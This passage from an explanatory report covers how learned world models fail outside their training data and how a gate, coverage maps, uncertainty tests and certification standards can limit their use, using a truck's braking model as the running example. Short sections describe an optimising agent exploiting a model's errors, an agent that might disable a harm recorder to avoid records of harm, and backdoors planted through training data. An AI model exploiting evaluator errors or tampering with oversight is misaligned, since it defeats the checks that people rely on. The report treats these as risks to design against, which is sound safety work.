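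Events within the range of the training data can also be hard to predict because they are rare. Pangu-Weather generally predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it does worse than those models on the few that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

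*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) used two ERA5-trained models to simulate the climate of 1981–2014. NeuralGCM, which combines physics equations with a neural network, had been trained on all 34 of those years, and ACE2, which learns entirely from data, on 19 of them. Both underestimated how much extreme heat had increased in the US Southwest. They had been trained for accuracy over hours to days, which doesn't guarantee the right trend over decades. A truck's planner that chains many short predictions has the same problem on a smaller scale.

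### Orbits predicted without the law of gravity

Weather archives always contain some error, which could cause a model trained on them to fail. Simulated planetary data avoids this problem because the simulator computes every position from a known law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not trained on had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match.

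They then asked whether the network had learned gravity. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was

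$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)),$$

in which distance plays no part. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions found Newton's law every time, so the task was solvable.

Vafa and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the board game Othello. Networks trained on game records nearly always suggested legal moves. But when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged, which suggests it had recovered only as much of the board as it needed to suggest legal moves.

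The force test gives the network a new task but doesn't put planets in conditions beyond the training range. It still shows which regularities the network uses when it has little data. The network might have learned the right law in a form that further training failed to bring out, but a developer who needed correct predictions for an unfamiliar solar system would have little reason to rely on that.

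### Three assumptions that changed the result

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) simplified the problem to one planet per simulation and a single time step to look for the cause of this failure. They changed three assumptions built into the network or its training.

The first concerns space. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random code, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, it recovered only a rough map of positions. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which preserve distances.

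That created a second problem, because small errors built up as the network used its own predictions as inputs, and they often sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to past positions during training solved this by teaching the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set.

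The network still didn't represent gravity precisely. With the last 100 positions as input, it appeared to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue the curve, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The third change was to give it only the last two positions. Two successive positions give the planet's location and velocity, which are enough to predict the next position using Newton's laws. Liu and colleagues then tested how well a simple linear formula could read two kinds of quantity from the network's internal values.

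| Positions used as input | Force on the planet, $R^2$ | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Both networks were trained on data from the same simulator, so the choice of input determined which account of the motion each one learned. The network that fitted ellipses was more accurate at long predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting the model with the lower test error would therefore have given a developer the one without the precise representation of force.

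Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that represents forces would do far better in situations outside its training data, but they present this as speculation and don't test it. The strength of the sun's gravity is the same in every orbit they simulated, as friction is in the truck's logs, so even a network that represents forces has no examples from which to learn how a heavier sun would change a planet's path. Researchers may also be able to read a force out of a network that doesn't use it to make predictions.

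### Moving objects in generated video

A network trained on video also has to find the objects before it can predict their motion. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simple simulated scenes in which shapes moved and collided exactly according to classical mechanics. The generators were almost perfect on new scenes with speeds and sizes within the training range. They also got better at unfamiliar combinations of familiar objects as the variety of combinations in training grew. They failed outside the training range, and larger models and more data didn't fix this.

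When the training videos included slow and fast objects but nothing in between, an object that started at a medium speed tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the speeds in the training set, although nothing was pushing it. Kang and colleagues conclude that the generators imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. The generators matched examples mainly by colour, followed by size, speed and shape, so one trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a square.

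FourCastNet similarly underestimated the strength of storms that were stronger than any in its training data. In both cases the model moved an unfamiliar state towards familiar ones. This type of error would be especially hard to detect with a gate, because the prediction looks normal.

### Why some models reached beyond their data

Wherever a learned weather model succeeded with an event new to a region, its training data contained comparable events with the same mechanism in another region. Similar values without the same mechanism weren't enough. Training on deep storms outside the tropics didn't help FourCastNet with tropical cyclones, but training on tropical cyclones from another ocean did. Likewise, data from icy stops by similar trucks in another country could prepare the haulage firm's model for the first icy morning at home, provided the logs include something that distinguishes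 ice from dry road, such as a friction reading, and the firm's own trucks can measure it. Records of where and how each fleet collected its data would help the firm find out whether the training set includes such stops, and so when its gate should refuse to act.

The other way to extend a model beyond its training conditions is to build in an assumption that rules out the wrong functions. HRES does this with the equations of motion. Liu and colleagues did it by limiting the network to two positions, which they chose because they already knew Newton's laws. An engineer who knows how friction affects braking can do the same for the truck, but there may be no equivalent for an environment that nobody understands well. Building in some physics also doesn't guarantee better results. Rucker and colleagues found that ACE2, which has no physics equations, reproduced the warming at different heights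 over the northern mid-latitudes better than NeuralGCM, which has some.

Accuracy inside the training range was a poor guide to which models would succeed outside it. FourCastNet scored equally well on global weather with and without strong cyclones in its training data, and the orbit model with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 had not learned gravity. The haulage firm could run a test like the cyclone experiment on its existing data by withholding the fastest tenth of its stops, training on the rest, and checking whether the model predicts the withheld stops. Success would give the firm some reason to trust the model at higher speeds, but not on ice.

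## Using data records to decide when the model may gate an action

The haulage firm's records can show that nobody collected data on ice, though they can't make the model accurate there. The gate can therefore approve an action where the firm has enough evidence about the model's errors and refuse it elsewhere. Chemical regulators have used a similar limit for two decades.

### Domains of applicability in toxicology

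Toxicologists use (quantitative) structure-activity relationship models, or (Q)SARs, to predict a substance's effects from its chemical structure. In its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends that a model used for regulation should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The domain must be defined because these models simplify chemistry and give reliable predictions only for some structures, properties and mechanisms.

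Experience then showed that even a valid model can make an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore has assessors check each prediction as well as the model. They normally disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the domain, and they need other evidence that a prediction is reliable when the substance is near the boundary. They also trust a prediction less when the substance falls in a sparse region of the training data, even if it is within the overall range.

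Some of these models search a molecule for fragments that cause harm. When such a model finds none, it may predict that the substance is harmless only because its training data lacked the relevant fragment. The truck's model makes the same mistake when it predicts a normal stop on ice.

### From collection records to a coverage map

A coverage map shows where the firm has enough evidence to rely on the model. Suppose the firm has since collected some stops on wet roads and an icy test track. It could build the map in four steps:

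1. Hold back some of the logged stops from training, and use the collection records to find the speed, braking force, road surface, truck and date of each.
2. Discard copies, generated data and records without a valid signature.
3. Sort the remaining stops into cells, each covering a range of similar states and actions.
4. Open a cell to the gate only if it holds enough stops to limit the model's error rate.

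Suppose the firm wants to be 99.9% confident that fewer than 1% of stops in a cell overrun the prediction by a metre or more. It then needs 688 independent stops without such an overrun, because $0.99^{688} \approx 0.001$. If no stop in the table overran by that much, the gate may use the four cells with at least 688 stops.

| Road and braking | Up to 50 km/h | 50–80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, gentle | 6,200 | 2,900 |
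| Dry, full force | 740 | 95 |
| Wet, gentle | 1,100 | 410 |
| Wet, full force | 60 | 0 |
| Ice, any force | 40 | 0 |

Data integrity matters because false records can open a cell as well as mislead the model. Someone who added 688 invented icy stops to the test set could cause the gate to rely on the model on ice. Collection records can also show differences that the sensors missed. If the truck has no friction sensor, its data can't show whether a stop from 50 km/h happened on dry or icy road, but the date, place and weather report can show that every recorded stop was on dry road. The firm can then limit the gate to dry roads, provided the truck has some way to recognise them.

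### Three ways to test a proposed action

The simplest test compares the current situation with declared operating conditions, such as "dry road, up to 50 km/h, sound tyres". Anyone can read and challenge such a list, but it may omit something important. In the cyclone experiment by Sun and colleagues, Hurricane Lee would have fallen within a declared range of air pressures even for networks that had never trained on a strong tropical cyclone. The test also fails if a truck leaves the declared conditions unnoticed. The firm can only learn how often this happens by auditing trips.

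Distance and density tests measure how close a proposed action is to recorded ones, or how common it was among them. Knuth and colleagues' robot planner used distance when it kept to a trusted domain around its training data. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, use density. For a planner $\pi$ and behaviour policy $\pi_b$, they calculate the weight

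$$\alpha_\pi(x, a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)},$$

which says how much more often the planner takes action $a$ in situation $x$ than the people or machines in the data did. If drivers braked at full force in 0.5% of cases and the planner does so in 50%, the weight is 100. Their certificate compares the planner with an alternative action $b$:

$$\text{Cert}_b = \text{predicted gain over } b - \hat\varepsilon\, \lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert.$$

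Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's error on held-out data, and the last factor measures how differently the data supports the two choices. With a predicted gain of 0.3, an error of 0.05 and a difference of 4, the certificate is 0.1 and the planner's choice passes. With a difference of 10, the certificate is −0.2, and the choice fails unless the developer tolerates a possible loss of 0.2.

Kim and colleagues tested this on tasks such as pushing blocks around a simulated table. They measured regret, the gap between the chosen action and the best one available, scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. Average regret was 0.06 for the 22% of decisions that passed and 0.38 for the rest. When they instead trusted the 22% with the best video quality on a standard measure, those decisions had an average regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest.

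The certificate is conservative, passing only 37% of decisions even where relevant data was plentiful and the models already planned well. Low average regret also doesn't show how often an approved action was dangerous. The method assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the logged actions and their outcomes, so it could be wrong about a truck whose drivers slowed for ice that no sensor recorded.

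A third test measures how much several networks, trained from different starting weights, disagree in their predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) sets the alarm level by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to fix a rate of false alarms. For instance, the firm could score the disagreement on each of 999 ordinary trips and set the alarm level at the 950th lowest score. A new trip from the same mix of conditions would then have at least a 95% chance of scoring at or below that level. This guarantee covers only trips from that mix. The calibration data contains no icy trips, so any share of them could also score below the alarm level.

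Disagreement between networks can also fall while their predictions get worse. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, examined a common type of model that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. When the model started from unfamiliar situations, its predictions tended to drift back towards familiar internal states. The networks then agreed with each other, even though the predicted motion differed from the simulator's. If the familiar states had high rewards, the model overestimated the reward. The evidence for the drift itself is qualitative, but FourCastNet's forecasts look similar, with strong storms weakening towards familiar strengths. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that obstacles disappeared from a planner's predicted futures in a driving simulator. The disagreement signal detected obstacles with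 an AUC of 0.52, about the same as guessing.

The planner in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) used the same type of internal-state model that Berger and colleagues studied, so the two failures may be related.

| Test | Evidence that it works | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Declared conditions | People can audit the list | A pressure range would have admitted Hurricane Lee, and all 255 forecasts of it were too weak |
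| Distance or density | Regret of 0.06 for decisions that passed, 0.38 for the rest | It withheld 63% of decisions even where data was plentiful |
| Disagreement | Developers can fix the rate of false alarms on familiar trips | AUC of 0.52 for obstacles lost from the prediction |

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Kim and colleagues did compare density with uncertainty, but only as guides to which new data to collect. With 300 new clips, choosing actions that the data lacked reduced regret to about 0.30, while choosing those the model was most uncertain about reduced it only to 0.38. The firm could also require an action to pass all three tests. If each test wrongly refuses 5% of familiar actions, the three together wrongly refuse at most 15%.

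### Approval, refusal and fallback

The gate approves an action if it lies in an open cell and the model predicts a safe result, and otherwise refuses it. A moving truck still has to do something after a refusal, so the gate also needs a fallback action that is backed by evidence. Full braking on ice would be a poor fallback, because the icy cells are closed.

The gate therefore has to act before the truck reaches the unfamiliar road. Slowing from 50 to 20 km/h takes about 12 m on dry road, where the firm has plenty of data. Seo and colleagues build a robot safety filter that looks ahead in this way. It treats high disagreement as a failure, alongside known failures such as knocking over a tower of blocks. The filter estimates how close the robot will come to either kind of failure even if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If that is too close, a fallback policy takes over.

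*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* lists other responses to high risk or unreliable uncertainty estimates, including replanning, taking more sensor readings and handing control to a person. It warns that people may trust the system too much when it hands them control. A driver who sees a convincing video of the truck stopping in time may approve an action that the gate blocked.

### How a search finds the model's errors

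A proposer can search for the actions that the model rates best, whereas the weather is not chosen based on a forecast. Some of these actions look good only because the model is wrong about them. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that optimisation can favour actions whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic.

Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model then overrates the action it ranks highest by about $3.2\sigma$ on average. The average is about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 actions and $3.9\sigma$ for 10,000.

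For the truck, suppose 1,000 plans each need 33 m to stop, the gap is 30 m, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 m. For any particular plan, the model has a 0.13% chance of wrongly predicting that the truck will stop within the gap. The chance of at least one such error across the 1,000 plans is 74%, and one is enough for the proposer to find a plan that passes. Similar plans usually have similar errors, which lowers this chance, but that similarity isn't guaranteed.

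The search also tends to pick plans outside the covered region. Suppose 990 plans lie inside it, with typical errors of 0.5 m, and 10 lie outside, with typical errors of 5 m. The largest error in a plan's favor averages about 1.6 m among the 990 and about 7.7 m among the 10. If all the plans are equally good, the best-looking one is among those 10 about 99% of the time. The firm can measure the errors inside the region and add a suitable margin, but it doesn't know how large a margin to add outside it.

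A policy trained to keep a robot safe can exploit a model's errors in the same way. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), unfamiliar actions can cause the model to predict transitions that would never happen, and a safety policy trained on those predictions may learn to overestimate safety.

More search helps only when the training data is good enough. When 5% of Kim and colleagues' training clips showed a non-default action, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 reduced one model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. When only 0.5% did, scoring more than 16 candidates left the standard model's regret at about 0.75.

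### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning met this problem early, because their agents learn from fixed records and can't test a promising action before relying on it. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward when the model is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form as

$$\tilde r(s, a) = r(s, a) - \lambda\, u(s, a),$$

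where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Ideally, $u$ would be the model's actual error, but *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate this without knowing the true dynamics. Developers have to use an upper limit or a substitute such as disagreement. In *MOPO*'s tests, agents did much better with either of two substitutes than with no penalty. On tasks that required going beyond the data, the networks' own estimates of their variance worked better than disagreement.

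*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that *MOReL* (2020) sorts pairs of states and actions into known and unknown, and adds an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Unknown pairs lead there, so the agent learns to avoid those pairs.

A gate can reach different decisions depending on whether it uses a penalty or a border. Suppose a shortcut over an icy pass has a predicted reward of 10 and a penalty of 4, while the ordinary road has a predicted reward of 5. An agent that subtracts the penalty still takes the pass, because 10 - 4 = 6, which is more than 5. If the agent instead has a border that correctly excludes the pass, it won't take the pass however high the predicted reward is.

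Later methods refine the penalty or try to do without it. MOBILE (2023) penalises uncertainty about an action's long-run value rather than about the next state. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that penalties estimated from random samples can vary so much that they disrupt training. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains 128 networks and keeps those that score best on held-out data.

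Kim and colleagues compared four pessimistic rules, such as judging each action by its worst predicted outcome, with their own method, which combines the certificate with retraining and new data. When there was little relevant data and every method received the same 300 extra clips, the certificate-guided method had a regret of 0.39, and the pessimistic rules had regrets of 0.43 to 0.50. The best of these rules required running ten world models instead of one. Most of the improvement came from the clips, which alone reduced the standard model's regret from 0.69 to 0.44.

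### Rejecting an action if a plausible theory predicts harm

A gate can also apply caution to theories instead of regions of data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, starts with a list of theories of how the world works. Each has a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrives. The gate excludes theories that have become too implausible and rejects an action if any remaining theory assigns it too high a probability of harm.

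To decide which theories remain, the gate ranks them by their current weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior weight, $D$ the data so far and $x$ the proposed action in its context. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at every moment and for every proposal,

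$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D).$$

The bound holds because genuine data rarely reduces the true theory's weight by a large factor. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, that weight never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$. Since $\delta P(\tau^*)$ exceeds $\alpha$ and the combined weight used for comparison is at most 1, the gate keeps the true theory. The most pessimistic theory that remains therefore predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

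In the truck example, the firm might give the friction-free formula a prior weight of 0.99 and the full formula 0.01. Dry-road logs would not change these weights. For a stop from 50 km/h on ice with a 30 m gap, the friction-free formula predicts no harm and the full formula predicts a near-certain collision. The weighted average risk is about 1%, so a gate with a 5% limit would approve the stop. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005 for the cautious gate to keep the full formula. At $\alpha = 0.0004$, the gate keeps it and refuses the stop.

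If the full formula were not on the list, its prior weight would be zero and the guarantee would not apply. The designer also can't know the true theory's weight when choosing $\alpha$. A very small $\alpha$ is safer but lets in far-fetched theories. Suppose one of them, with a weight of 0.001, is that brakes fail on every road missing from the logs. The existing logs contain no evidence against it, so the gate would block driving on every new road.

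The paper's experiments show this trade-off in a simulated game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and dies if a reward exceeds a limit. Over 10,000 games, a gate with $\alpha$ near 0 blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, the gate blocked few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the gate performed about as well as one that averaged the theories. The limit on risk per action also has to be strict, because an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying.

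The bound assumes that the true theory produced the data, so it depends on the data's integrity. A forged log of a 14 m stop from 50 km/h on ice would make the full formula look almost impossible, and the gate might discard the formula. The paper raises a related problem with records of harm. The theories "this action causes harm" and "this action causes a record of harm" fit the data equally well while the recorder works, so an agent might satisfy the second by disabling the recorder. With a small enough $\alpha$, the gate keeps both theories while the recorder works, and it can refuse a first act of tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

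Calculating the weights for realistic theories also takes a lot of computation. The paper suggests training a neural network to approximate them, but acknowledges that the agent proposing actions might then learn to exploit the network's errors, which would reintroduce the search problem that the weights are meant to solve.

### Keeping the map up to date

A coverage map describes past conditions. If worn tyres reduce dry-road friction from 0.7 to 0.6, a stop from 50 km/h takes 16.4 m instead of 14 m. The firm can detect this change by comparing every approved stop with its prediction and closing a cell when overruns become too common. *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a similar safety filter that continuously estimates the model's error while a robot works and plans for the worst outcome consistent with that estimate. The paper reports better safety than existing methods in simulation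 and on real hardware.

The gate also changes the data, because the logs contain no outcomes for actions it refuses. More driving therefore can't open a closed cell. Kim and colleagues found that clips from ordinary use help, but less than targeted ones. Adding 300 clips of actions chosen by their cautious planner reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.41, while adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced it to about 0.30. Their planner could still occasionally choose rare actions, whereas the gate refuses them, so the firm needs separate trials, for instance on a test track, to open new cells. Counting model-generated stops instead would be a mistake, because they add no evidence about the road.

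Retraining voids the old certificate, because the error limits in the map apply to only one set of weights. The firm can enforce this by putting the weights' hash in the certificate and setting the gate to block any other model. The new model must be tested on stops it hasn't trained on. If the firm adds last month's test stops to the training data, it needs at least 2,752 new ones across the four open cells. Monthly retraining would also produce 48 error limits a year. If each has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 4.8%.

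When a source turns out to be bad, lineage records show which parts of the map depended on it. Suppose 100 of the 740 dry-road stops at full force came from a truck with a faulty speed sensor. Removing them leaves 640, fewer than the required 688, so the gate can close that cell the same day, long before the firm retrains the model.

Whether the other cells can stay open depends on how the firm used the bad data. If it used the data only for training, tests on other trucks' stops still measure how often the installed model is wrong in ordinary use. But if the source was malicious, those tests could miss a backdoor, and the firm should withdraw the model. It should also trace any models trained on that model's output. The firm can't tell whether the recall applies to a model that began as a downloaded network with no training record.

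## How engineering standards weigh data origin against other evidence

An insurer or a road authority will want reasons to believe the haulage firm's coverage map, even if the firm trusts it. Engineers in spaceflight and aviation often have to justify a model to people who didn't build it. Their standards treat the origin of data as one kind of evidence among several, and good records can't make up for missing tests.

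### NASA's separate scores for pedigree and validation

NASA developed its standard for models after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, in response to an internal review and the accident investigators' findings. Under the current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), engineers rate a model from 0 to 4 on each of eleven factors. Five concern how developers built the model, and six concern the results of a particular use.

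One factor that engineering standards weigh is data pedigree, a record that traces data from its source through transmission, storage and processing to its final form. Engineers score it separately from validation, in which they compare the model's results with measurements.

| Level | Data pedigree | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All data traceable to the real system, and all acceptably accurate | Results match the real system in its operating environment, across its whole range of operation |
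| 3 | All data traceable to a sufficiently representative source, and all significant data acceptably accurate | Results match the real system in a representative environment, across a significant part of the range |
| 2 | Most data traceable to formal documents, with uncertainties at least estimated | Results match a representative system at points within the range |
| 1 | Some data traceable to informal documents | The concept behind the model suits its stated purpose |
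| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

A high pedigree score requires data to be accurate as well as traceable. If a truck's speed sensor reads 50 km/h when the truck is traveling at 55, its signed logs are fully traceable, but they can't reach level 3 because speed is significant data and the readings are wrong.

With accurate sensors, the firm could justifiably claim level 4 for pedigree using dry-road logs alone. Its validation score would depend on the intended use. The model might reach 3 or 4 for dry roads, but the same tests would cover only part of the range for driving in all weathers, which suggests level 2 at best. NASA allows no validation score above 1 unless the concept behind the model is sound, and a concept that leaves out friction is unsound for icy roads. A network with no friction reading would score 0 on validation for all-weather use, while its pedigree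 score would remain 4.

NASA advises against combining the scores, because an average can hide a very low one. Suppose the truck model scores 4 for pedigree, 4 for verification (whether the code does what its designers intended), 3 for technical review, 4 for process management and 0 for validation. Its average is a respectable 3, even though nobody has shown that the model works on the roads in question.

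One of the six factors for a particular use is the pedigree of the live inputs, such as the truck's current speed and friction readings. Another is how well engineers know which variables change the result most. Dry-road logs can't show how much friction changes it.

### Data requirements in aviation

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that aircraft makers want learned models for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily handle, such as perception in poor visibility. Developers of conventional aircraft software derive code from detailed requirements, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, so they can't trace it back to requirements in the same way.

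In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes to fill this gap with "learning assurance". A company seeking approval first defines the model's operating conditions, then sets requirements for the data, including its origin, accuracy, protection from corruption, completeness and representativeness. The company must be able to trace each dataset back to its source and reproduce every processing step.

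When data comes from an outside supplier, EASA lets the company trace it back only to a later stage and treat that stage as the origin, provided the company explains how the data was managed before then. If the haulage firm bought another fleet's logs under such a rule, its own trace could begin at delivery, and it would rely on the supplier's account of the sensors' history.

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the range of operating conditions into boxes and counting the data points in each, much as the firm did for its coverage map. It warns that this takes expert judgement, because reliable information about how often each condition occurs is hard to get. EASA made completeness and representativeness one of the three tasks of MLEAP, a two-year research project on approving machine learning.

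Companies must also provide a limit on the gap between the model's error in development and its error in use. One traditional formula calculates this from the training data:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. If the firm trains a fairly small model, with $d = 1{,}000$, on 10,000 stops and sets $\delta = 0.001$, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points. Testing the finished model on 10,000 separate stops gives a margin of 1.95 points. To get the same margin from the training data, the firm would need about 29 million stops.

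EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks, and suggests limits based on test data as an alternative. Genuine test data is therefore especially valuable to a company seeking approval. Neither kind of limit covers unfamiliar conditions such as ice. EASA asks for separate tests of these conditions and a way to detect them in operation.

### The unfinished aviation standard

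EASA's concept paper is guidance, and the matching industry standard is late. The aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are developing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their committee was formed in 2019 and opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's AI working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

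The first version will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning, according to The Air Current. Fitting an environment model to recorded transitions is supervised learning, so a similar model for aircraft could qualify if its developers froze the weights. A model that kept learning during operation would not qualify, and EASA also excludes such models in Issue 02. The first version also doesn't cover a proposer trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans to publish a gap analysis for reinforcement learning in June 2027.

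In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed an Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and covers operations in which the human user may be absent. The consultation closed on 12 August. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report also published in June 2026, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

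### Security guidance and the EU AI Act

Security agencies give provenance more weight because they start from the threat of an attacker. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in several countries recommend tracking where data came from, checking hashes and signing each revision. They cover risks from data suppliers, deliberately altered data, and data drift (changes over time in the data a system receives). Signatures help with the first two, but an authentic dataset can still become outdated, so for drift the agencies recommend monitoring the system's inputs and outputs.

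Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect data and where it comes from. Their datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. A firm that trained a model on signed logs from southern Spain and used it in Finland in January could meet the requirement on origin but still breach the one on setting.

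These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act applies to aircraft and road vehicles indirectly, through each sector's safety laws. EASA has therefore proposed specifications for aviation in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A haulage firm in the EU would likewise need to consult vehicle law for the details.

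### A safety argument for the truck

A safety argument connects these kinds of evidence by breaking a claim about safety into sub-claims and giving the evidence for each. In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building such arguments for machine learning. They ask developers to explain why their data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

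Balance can conflict with representativeness. A representative sample of ordinary driving would contain very few emergency stops, while a balanced one might contain thousands. The firm can use the balanced set for training, but an error rate averaged over that set won't match the rate on the road, so the firm should report the error rate for each cell of the coverage map instead.

AMLAS also keeps the final verification data away from the team that develops the model. *Verification of the learned model*, related guidance from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, calls for evidence on every defined operating scenario and for test data that doesn't overlap with the training data.

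Suppose the firm wants to argue that fewer than 2% of the stops its gate approves will end beyond the available gap. The gate keeps a one-metre margin, and the coverage map has four open cells.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | If training-data records are lost | If test-data records are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate approves stops only in open cells | Review and tests of the gate's code | Stands | Stands |
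| The truck reports the wrong surface for fewer than 1% of approved stops | An audit of 300 randomly chosen approvals, with no errors | Stands | Stands |
| In each open cell, fewer than 1% of the proposer's stops overrun the prediction by a metre or more | 688 independent test stops per cell, with no such overrun | Stands, if the test stops are newer than the weights | Falls |
| Nobody has planted a hidden trigger in the model | Signed logs, a record of training and a random seed chosen by the firm | Falls | Stands |
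| The installed model is the one the firm tested | A matching hash of the weights | Stands | Stands |
| After a refusal, the truck can slow down safely | Trials of the fallback on dry road | Stands | Falls |

This argument uses test stops that the proposer chose, because a search can pick out cases where the model is wrong. The 2% is the sum of the 1% limit on wrong surfaces and the 1% limit on overruns. The audit gives about 95% confidence and each of the four cells gives 99.9%, so the firm can be at least 94% confident that all these limits hold.

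A real fleet would need a much stricter target. To show with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one stop in 100,000 overruns, the firm would need about 690,000 test stops per cell without an overrun. The firm is unlikely to collect that many emergency stops, so it would have to rely partly on the physics of braking or a larger safety margin.

If the contractor then loses every record of the training data, the measured error rate is still valid, provided the firm drove its test stops after the weights were final. Otherwise the firm would need to prove that the contractor hadn't trained on those stops. But the firm can no longer support its claim about hidden triggers, and more testing can't fully make up for the lost records, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors are undetectable by any feasible test. How serious this is depends on who might want to attack the trucks, a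 risk that test stops can't measure and the 2% figure doesn't include.

Provenance matters more for a model that nobody can read. If the firm used the textbook braking formula instead of a network, its engineers could read the whole model and rule out a hidden trigger without any training records.

Losing the test records would do more immediate damage, because the firm would no longer have evidence for its error rate. But the firm could replace those records by driving new stops under supervision, whereas the contractor can't recreate the lost history of a finished model.

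None of the sub-claims concerns the model's accuracy on ice, because the icy cells are closed.

### Who can check the claims

The firm, an independent assessor and a regulator would each see different parts of this evidence.

| Who | What they can usually see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, code, weights and failed experiments | It wants approval and chooses which results to report |
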